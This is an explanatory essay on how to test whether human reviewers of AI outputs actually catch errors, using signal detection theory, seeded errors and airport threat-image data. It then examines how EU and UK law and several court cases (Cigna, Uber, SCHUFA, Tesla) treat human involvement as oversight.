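An organisation can log every approval its supervisors give and still not know whether they catch mistakes. A high approval rate, like that of Claude Code users, may come from careful people supervising a safe system or careless people supervising a dangerous one. To tell these apart, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, then count how many of the wrong outputs and how many of the correct ones the supervisor approved.

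Suppose an AI system drafts 2,000 replies to customers each week, and reviewers approve or reject every one. One percent of the replies are wrong. The reviewers reject 60 percent of the wrong replies (their catch rate) and 2 percent of the correct ones (their false rejection rate).

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Correct replies | about 1,940 | about 40 | 1,980 |
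| Total | about 1,948 | about 52 | 2,000 |

These reviewers approve about 97 percent of the replies, while a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Someone who rejected 52 replies a week at random, without reading any, would also approve about 97 percent, but would catch a wrong reply only about once every two weeks. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful.

Accuracy is no better as a measure. The team makes the right decision on 1,952 replies, or 97.6 percent. Because 99 percent of the replies are correct, someone who approved everything unread would score higher. Judged by accuracy, the team is worse than having no reviewer, even though it stops 12 of the week's 20 errors.

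### The signal detection view of oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. They propose studying this with signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers used to separate sensitivity to a signal from reluctance to report it. They use the term "response bias" for how readily a reviewer reports an error.

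Both can be calculated from the catch rate and the false rejection rate:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)
- response bias: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the team above, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(2%) is −2.05, so d′ is about 2.3 and c is 0.9. A positive c means the reviewers are reluctant to reject. The table shows what would happen if they became less reluctant without getting better at telling correct cases from incorrect ones.

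| Response bias (c) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Errors caught per week | Correct replies rejected per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 2% | 12 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 5% | 15 | 97 |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 18 | 246 |

Telling the team to be stricter may move it from the first row to the second, where it catches three more errors but also rejects 57 more correct replies. To catch 18 errors while still rejecting only 40 correct replies, the team would need a d′ of about 3.2. Reaching that probably requires better evidence or more knowledge of the subject. The calculation assumes that the evidence for right and wrong replies follows two bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real work.

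*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring only the share of errors caught can be misleading, although its reviewers were language models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which had been altered to break one of the user's requirements. The models caught at least 99 percent of these planted errors. But as the explanation attached to each recommendation became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 percent of the correct recommendations to 96 percent.

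### The procedure

False rejections are cheap to measure. In the example, an expert only has to recheck the 52 rejected replies to find that 40 were fine. Missed errors are expensive, because the eight that got through are hidden among 1,948 approved replies. Seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real cases, avoid most of that search. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. **Define an error.** The organisation writes down what reviewers should reject, precisely enough for two experts to agree on most cases. Some of this is a choice. Before anyone can count unfair outputs, for example, the organisation has to choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out.
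2. **Estimate how common errors are.** Experts check a random sample of the AI's outputs without seeing what the reviewers decided. A small sample won't do. If they found two errors in 200 replies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6 percent.
3. **Seed known errors.** Someone adds wrong outputs to the ordinary queue, in the same format as the rest and in roughly the mix of types that the sample revealed. A separate list identifies them, so that none reaches a customer.
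4. **Record catches and false rejections.** A reviewer may reject a seeded error for the wrong reason, so the record should include the reason. Chen and colleagues did this and found that 98 percent of their models' catches named the requirement that the recommendation actually broke.
5. **Compute the uncertainty.** A catch rate from a few dozen seeded errors is a rough estimate, and the report to managers should give its range.
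6. **Compare with no reviewer.** The organisation works out how many errors would have got through without the review, and what the review cost.
7. **Act on the result.** Managers decide beforehand what result would lead them to retrain reviewers, change the screen they use, send them fewer cases or replace the review with another safeguard. They repeat the test when the AI or the staff changes.

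The fourth step should be to trace each output to its destination. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found and removed invented authorities in an AI-generated draft. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. If his account is right, he detected the error but did not stop it, so it should not count as a catch. Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, recommends tying each approval to a specific version of the document.

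### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the team catches 30 of 50 seeded errors. The observed catch rate, p, is 60 percent, but another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6, n = 50 and z = 1.96 (the value for 95 percent confidence), the interval runs from about 46 to 72 percent, so the reviewers may be missing anywhere from about 28 to 54 percent of the errors. If they caught 120 of 200 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 53 and 67 percent. Halving the width takes about four times as many seeded errors.

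At 20 seeded errors a week, the team would see 50 in two and a half weeks. Comparing individual reviewers takes far longer, as research on airport baggage screeners shows. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 seeded threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They consider 0.7 a minimum for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining.

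Their data fitted a standard formula for how reliability grows with test length. By that formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 seeded threats per person, and 0.9 about 390. If four reviewers shared the 20 seeded errors a week equally, each would need a year and a half to reach 390. These numbers would change if office reviewers differ from each other more or less than screeners do, but differences between reviewers after only a month are probably due to luck.

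### Whether the review is worth its cost

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes effective oversight as involvement that has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Both definitions require comparing outcomes with what would have happened without oversight.

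In the example, the reviewer cuts the number of wrong replies that reach customers from 20 a week to eight, but also rejects 40 correct ones. Leaving wages aside, the review is worthwhile if a wrong reply does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false rejection (40 false rejections divided by 12 errors caught). That condition is easy to meet if a wrong reply tells a customer to take the wrong dose of a medicine, and harder to meet if it gives the wrong opening hours for a shop.

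If software also screens the outputs, the fair comparison is between software with a supervisor and software alone, because people may stop little of what the software misses, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

A capacity check can show that a review arrangement is unworkable before anyone seeds an error. The organisation multiplies the number of cases by the minutes each one needs and compares the result with the hours available. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking 2,000 replies a week takes 100 hours. Dealing with 52 rejections at 15 minutes each adds 13 hours. Four reviewers with 20 hours a week each have only 80 hours. After the rejections, that leaves about two minutes per reply, so they must hurry, skip some replies or fall behind. Hopkins similarly warns about AI tools that save ten minutes of drafting but add fifteen minutes of checking for an experienced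 colleague.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) and the pair will catch 84 percent. Real pairs usually catch fewer, because errors that are hard for one person tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 60 percent overall. Both miss an easy error 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and a hard one 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so together they catch 75 percent of all errors and miss 25 percent. Five wrong replies a week would get through, compared with about three if the misses were unrelated. The misses overlap even if both reviewers work alone and equally hard. If each relies on the other, as people in Skitka's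 pairs may have done, the second reviewer helps even less.

A second reviewer would also increase the number of correct replies rejected each week from 40 to about 78, if either reviewer can reject a reply and their false rejections are independent.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which having two people search reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which it did not. An organisation can measure the benefit of a second reviewer for itself by giving two reviewers the same seeded errors separately and counting how many both miss.

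### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on how often errors occur. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Unlike the double jumps on Mackworth's clock, the targets stayed on the screen until the person answered, so brief lapses of attention don't explain the misses.

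*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that some less striking results were never published. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no clear advantage over novices.

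This is a reason to distrust catch rates from tests in which many of the answers are wrong. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, for example, participants had good reason to expect errors. The difference could be large. In the table of response biases above, a reviewer with no bias either way would catch 88 percent of errors, while the reluctant team, with the same sensitivity, catches 60 percent. What reviewers are looking for can also be far rarer in real work than in the invented example. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

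Most attempts to reduce these misses have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find rare targets. It gave them bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

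### Seeded threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used seeded errors in live work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the image again with the threat removed. If not, staff examine the bag itself.

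Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these threats predicted their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is stronger evidence than most organisations have about their reviewers, though it comes from a single airport. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.31) in one dataset and none in another.

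The scores are useful only if the images are hard enough. The figure of 100 threats per screener holds when screeners catch fewer than 90 percent on average. If nearly everyone catches nearly everything, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly due to chance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) therefore recommends combining data over time and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners have to find.

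Another limitation of threat projection is that the usual system records hits and misses but not false alarms, so its scores don't show whether a screener calls for far too many searches. Systems that insert an image of a whole bag can measure false alarms too, because they can also show bags known to be harmless.

The data can guide work schedules as well as identify weak screeners. CASRA (2018), a Zurich research centre on aviation security, describes a study that used projected threats to track screeners' performance through their shifts. When the workload was high, the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes, at first by about 2 percent and then increasingly fast.

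### How seeding changes the reviewer

Seeded errors make errors more common, so they can improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Targets appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary trials. In some blocks, the researchers added trials that always contained a target, and for some students these trials also showed where the target had been.

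In the last of the four experiments, people found 68.7 percent of the targets in ordinary trials when there were no extra trials, and 74.4 percent when there were. False alarms stayed below 2 percent. But almost all of the gain was for the kind of letter that made up 80 percent of the extra trials, where detection rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9 to 69.9 percent could have been due to chance. The difference may be because people looked more at shapes resembling the target they saw most often, as eye tracking in an earlier experiment showed.

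If these results carry over to reviewing, a team that seeds only misspelt names would get better at finding misspelt names but stay about as likely to miss an invented refund policy. The measured catch rate would then overstate how well the team protects customers. However, letters on a plain screen are very different from customer replies, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples would help people find a broader category of targets.

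Feedback also needs care. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards reporting that nothing was there in studies that told them after every trial whether they were right. A likely reason is that, when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback on seeded errors alone instead shows people that errors do occur and what one looks like. Becker's students did better overall when they received this feedback, although seeding helped even without it.

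### Objections to seeding

Seeded errors may not resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged 34 percent to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. When the software had placed the threat in a bag rather than among loose items in a tray, the screeners judged only 8 percent of images unrealistic in either way.

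Reviewers could learn to spot signs that an error was planted instead of the error itself. A baggage screener who looks for odd overlaps in the X-ray image will score well on planted threats but may still miss a real bomb. The same could happen in an office if every planted reply involved a customer with no order history. Planting the AI's real mistakes from past audits should make such signs harder to find.

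The organisation can also check whether its seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the team rejects 12 genuinely wrong replies a week and catches real errors at the same 60 percent rate as seeded ones, there should be about 20 genuinely wrong replies in total, which leaves eight among the 1,948 approved, or 0.4 percent. If experts check a large random sample of approved replies and find that 2 percent are wrong, the seeded errors were too easy to catch. This check also finds types of error that nobody thought to seed.

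Another objection is that measurement becomes surveillance of staff. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching seeded errors has an incentive to reject anything doubtful, which raises the catch rate but also causes more correct outputs to be rejected.

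Reporting results for the team avoids much of this. Fifty seeded errors are also not enough to show much about each member, though they give some information about the team. Telling staff about the seeding seems fair and need not spoil the test, since the screeners in Buser's study knew about it and still missed projected threats. Seeding is harder to justify if managers have already failed the capacity check, because reviewers would then be held responsible for a workload they did not choose.

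### Who measures AI reviewers this way

Anthropic's 2026 test of people approving an agent's actions came close to this procedure, but it did not include a false rejection rate or measure people during their ordinary work.

The pharmaceutical industry has begun to say that human review needs testing. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff of AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, proposes a framework for validating AI agents in drug development. Under the framework, a company must validate human review as a control within the workflow, and cannot rate a use as less risky simply because a person will check it. Hopkins asks public bodies for similar evidence that reviewers can catch realistic failures under their working conditions.

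Many organisations may prefer a checklist to testing their supervisors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of checklist items: someone has told the supervisor about automation bias, the supervisor has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. An auditor can verify all of these quickly without learning whether the supervisor has ever caught an error. Testing whether supervisors catch errors takes expertise and money, the results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and for some errors, such as unfair decisions, people disagree about the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist and testing the supervisors themselves where it leaves doubt.

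## When law and liability treat a person's presence as oversight

An organisation that never tests its supervisors may still have to persuade a regulator or a court that they provide oversight. In Europe, the two main laws are the AI Act, which sets requirements for overseeing high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts letting a machine make important decisions about people on its own, which gives companies a reason to put a person in the process. When someone gets hurt, courts may also have to divide the blame between the supervisor and the company behind the machine.

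### The AI Act: five abilities and a duty on employers

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the provider must enable a supervisor to do. The examples here are invented.

| The supervisor must be able to | A recruiter using software that ranks applicants |
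|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows it reads foreign qualifications badly, and notices when everyone from one university drops to the bottom. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she is likely to accept a low rank without opening the application. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 compares applicants with each other and is not an 80 percent chance of doing the job well. |
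| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She can interview the person ranked last without asking permission. |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the process before it sends the rejection emails. |

A recruiter who just sits in front of the ranking may have none of these abilities. An inspector can check the last two by trying the controls. The first three depend on what the recruiter knows, so the inspector would have to question her or watch her work. The aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks, but the article does not set a minimum share of errors that she must catch or require proof that she has ever stopped one.

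Awareness of automation bias is the least promising item on the list, since Skitka's students still made many errors after being taught about the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, also finds this requirement hard to enforce, and argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can print a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how much time the recruiter has for each application.

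The employer is usually the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check each case, but the Act sets no maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

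The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows only that someone has the job, and perhaps whom they report to. Even a well-trained supervisor may lack information that the deployer cannot supply. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model. If that company does not share enough technical detail, the software's provider may be unable to document how the software works, and the recruiter may struggle to oversee it.

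The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching a face on a camera to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the second check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do particular harm when these authorities act on it, because it may lead to an arrest.

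Deployers do not have to comply with these articles yet. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties that were due to apply that August. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Courts have therefore not yet had to decide how much training or support is "necessary".

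### When a person's involvement takes a decision outside the GDPR's restriction

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

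The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could pay someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

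The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If the bank's decision alone counted, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

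The judgment makes it harder to use a person at the end of a chain to protect everyone earlier in it. It doesn't specify how much a decision must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 95 percent of low scorers presumably does, but a bank that refuses 60 percent after reading their accounts may not.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber, the ride-hailing company, had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The fine was for deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without warning or human involvement, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million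 for automating driver suspensions*.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that automatic suspensions were usually brief and that a computer had never made the final decision to deactivate someone permanently. The authority says software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber has appealed. The appeal may depend on evidence of who looked at each case and what they could change, and a policy promising human review does not provide that evidence.

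### The British change of 2025

British law keeps the idea of meaningful involvement but changes its legal consequences. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework with safeguards. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records.

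*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the UK Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, now classes a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK GDPR uses the same definition. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary, says that in practice a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

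A British employer whose reviewer fails this test has not necessarily broken the law, though an EU employer might have. The British employer must still provide the safeguards, and it will not do so if it wrongly believes that a person made the decision. This seems to happen often. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO found employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight.

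The official guidance is still unsettled. The ICO published a draft in March 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due that summer. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called it "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. In the EU, privacy lawyers were waiting in mid-2026 for joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

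### A doctor who signs denials in batches

In March 2023, the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. The system checked the test or treatment on each bill against the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it appropriate. If they did not match, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

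At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That timing limits the harm but does not remove it, because a patient may have to pay the bill.

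Although the GDPR did not protect these American patients, its criteria help show what the doctors' reviews lacked. The doctors had medical competence and, at least formally, the authority to refuse to sign. If the reporting is right, they did not consider the relevant data, and could hardly have done so in 1.2 seconds. A European regulator would probably treat such denials as solely automated. Cigna's point that PxDx was not AI would make no difference, since Article 22 covers any automated processing.

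That point could matter a good deal under the AI Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not claims handling. So the law with the more detailed requirements for supervisors might not apply to this case.

A defender of PxDx could argue that the medical judgment came earlier, when someone decided which diagnoses justify which test. That would be supervision over the loop, and it may be a sensible way to handle cheap, routine claims. In that case, the insurer should test the rules, audit the results, and not present a doctor's signature as a judgment about the patient. Since January 2025, California law has required a doctor or other qualified professional to decide any denial based on medical necessity and to consider the patient's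 own clinical circumstances.

### An official who almost never overrides the score

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change a profile but did so in about 0.6 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Reported reasons for leaving profiles unchanged included lack of time, fear of having to justify a change to a superior, and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

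The low override rate is suspicious but inconclusive, because the profiles may nearly always have been right. A regulator would need to know what the officials did before they agreed. Officials who interview the applicant and form a view are meaningfully involved even if they usually agree with the computer's profile, but those who just copy the profile into the file are not, whatever their job description says about discretion.

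An official's authority is also weaker in practice than on paper if changing a profile requires a written justification and accepting it does not. Participants in Beck's emissions study objected less when they had to type in a correction, which is a much smaller obstacle than writing a justification.

The applicant could also rely on SCHUFA to argue that the score itself is the decision. A court may accept this if the outcome follows the score almost every time, without having to establish what each official was thinking. The job centre's best defence would be to show that its officials catch a high proportion of errors planted to test them.

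### Who took the blame in Tempe and Key Largo

Regulators judge how oversight is arranged, while courts in accident cases also judge the person assigned to provide it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and intervene when needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator.

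In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

A civil jury in Florida divided the blame instead. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot, its partial automation system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car drove through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to trial in Miami in 2025.

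The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding, had taken his eyes off the road, and had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

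The jury divided responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. It found that McGee had failed at his task and that Tesla was still partly responsible because of how the car was designed and what drivers were told about it. The Arizona prosecution could not divide responsibility this way, because a criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty and Uber was not a defendant. The jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and another jury could weigh similar facts differently.

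### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a pattern in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense.

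One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the operators had acted on what the panel showed them. Elish also discusses the crash of Air France 447, where the public could easily picture a pilot pulling back on a stick but not the years of decisions about probes, warnings and training that came before.

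Vasquez fits the pattern only in part. She controlled where she looked and might well have prevented the crash if she had watched the road, so it would be wrong to treat her as a bystander. But she had no say in whether the car could brake for itself or how Uber checked that its operators were paying attention, and nobody else faced charges for those decisions.

Elish's idea is more useful for questioning how people divide blame than for deciding each party's share, because it does not specify how little control a person must have before blaming them becomes unfair. A reasonable approach is to list what each party could have changed. A recruiter who has authority, time and a readable application can fairly be held responsible for ignoring it. If her employer gives her ten seconds per applicant, much of the responsibility for what she misses belongs to the employer.

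### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. All assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the research shows they mostly cannot.

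Requiring human oversight helps a flawed system win acceptance even when the oversight fails as a safeguard. An agency can answer critics of a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, that official can take the blame, and attention shifts away from the people who bought or built the system.

In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and the company would not reveal how it calculated the score. The state's Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using such scores, provided that judges received written warnings about the scores' limits and did not treat them as decisive. The court accepted the secret formula partly because judges had discretion, though nobody had shown that judges could tell when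 a score was wrong.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that one is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. A benefits office that wanted to score claimants for fraud, for example, would have to test whether its staff can catch wrong scores, publish the results, and give up the plan if the office or the reviewers found it unacceptable.

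One reply to Green is that newer laws rely less on the supervisor. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data, documentation, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain despite those requirements. This weakens the charge that a person is there to excuse a bad system, but it does not fully answer Green, because the Act still does not require evidence that the person can deal with the remaining risks.

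The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that supervisors may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he proposes checks on supervisors, such as audits and decisions shared among several people, modelled on the way democracies limit officials' power. Like Green, Laux distrusts the lone reviewer, but he tries to repair human oversight rather than abandon it.

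Green's own remedy could also become a formality. An agency might run a small experiment on easy cases, and a busy public committee might approve the report without understanding it. The approval would then give a poor algorithm more legitimacy than a single official's signature could. Green also wrote only about governments. Nobody asks voters to approve an insurer's claims software or a car company's driver assistance, so a regulator would have to demand the evidence for those. Even with these objections, the most valuable part of his proposal still holds, which is that an organisation relying on human oversight should have to show beforehand that the oversight works.

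### What a person is good for besides catching errors

A person who catches few errors may still be useful in other roles. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles that lawmakers give to people in automated systems, including correcting mistakes, giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, and being accountable for the outcome. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want a person to play, because each requires different skills and working conditions.

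Perhaps the most useful role for a person is to hear appeals. If software flags a driver for taking a detour, the driver can explain that the road was closed. The person hearing the appeal then has information the software lacked, as Agarwal's radiologists did when they improved. They also know the decision is disputed, so they don't have to search for a rare error among thousands of correct results. A reviewer who misses most errors in a routine queue could do much better with appeals.

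People can also use discretion in cases the designers did not foresee. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who studies data protection, connects this with individual justice, the idea that each case should be judged on its own merits. A hiring score may penalise a two-year gap in employment because such gaps, on average, predict something the employer dislikes. A recruiter who learns that the applicant was caring for a dying parent can set the score aside. She may do this only a few times a year, which would hardly change her catch rate but would matter greatly to those applicants. The same freedom lets her make exceptions for people she likes, so the employer needs a record of her reasons.

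Making a person answerable for a decision is also useful if that person can explain it and do something about it. A named official who must justify a refusal in writing may think harder before signing, and the person refused has someone to question. If the official can only repeat that the computer gave a low score, the company has provided little more than someone to complain to.

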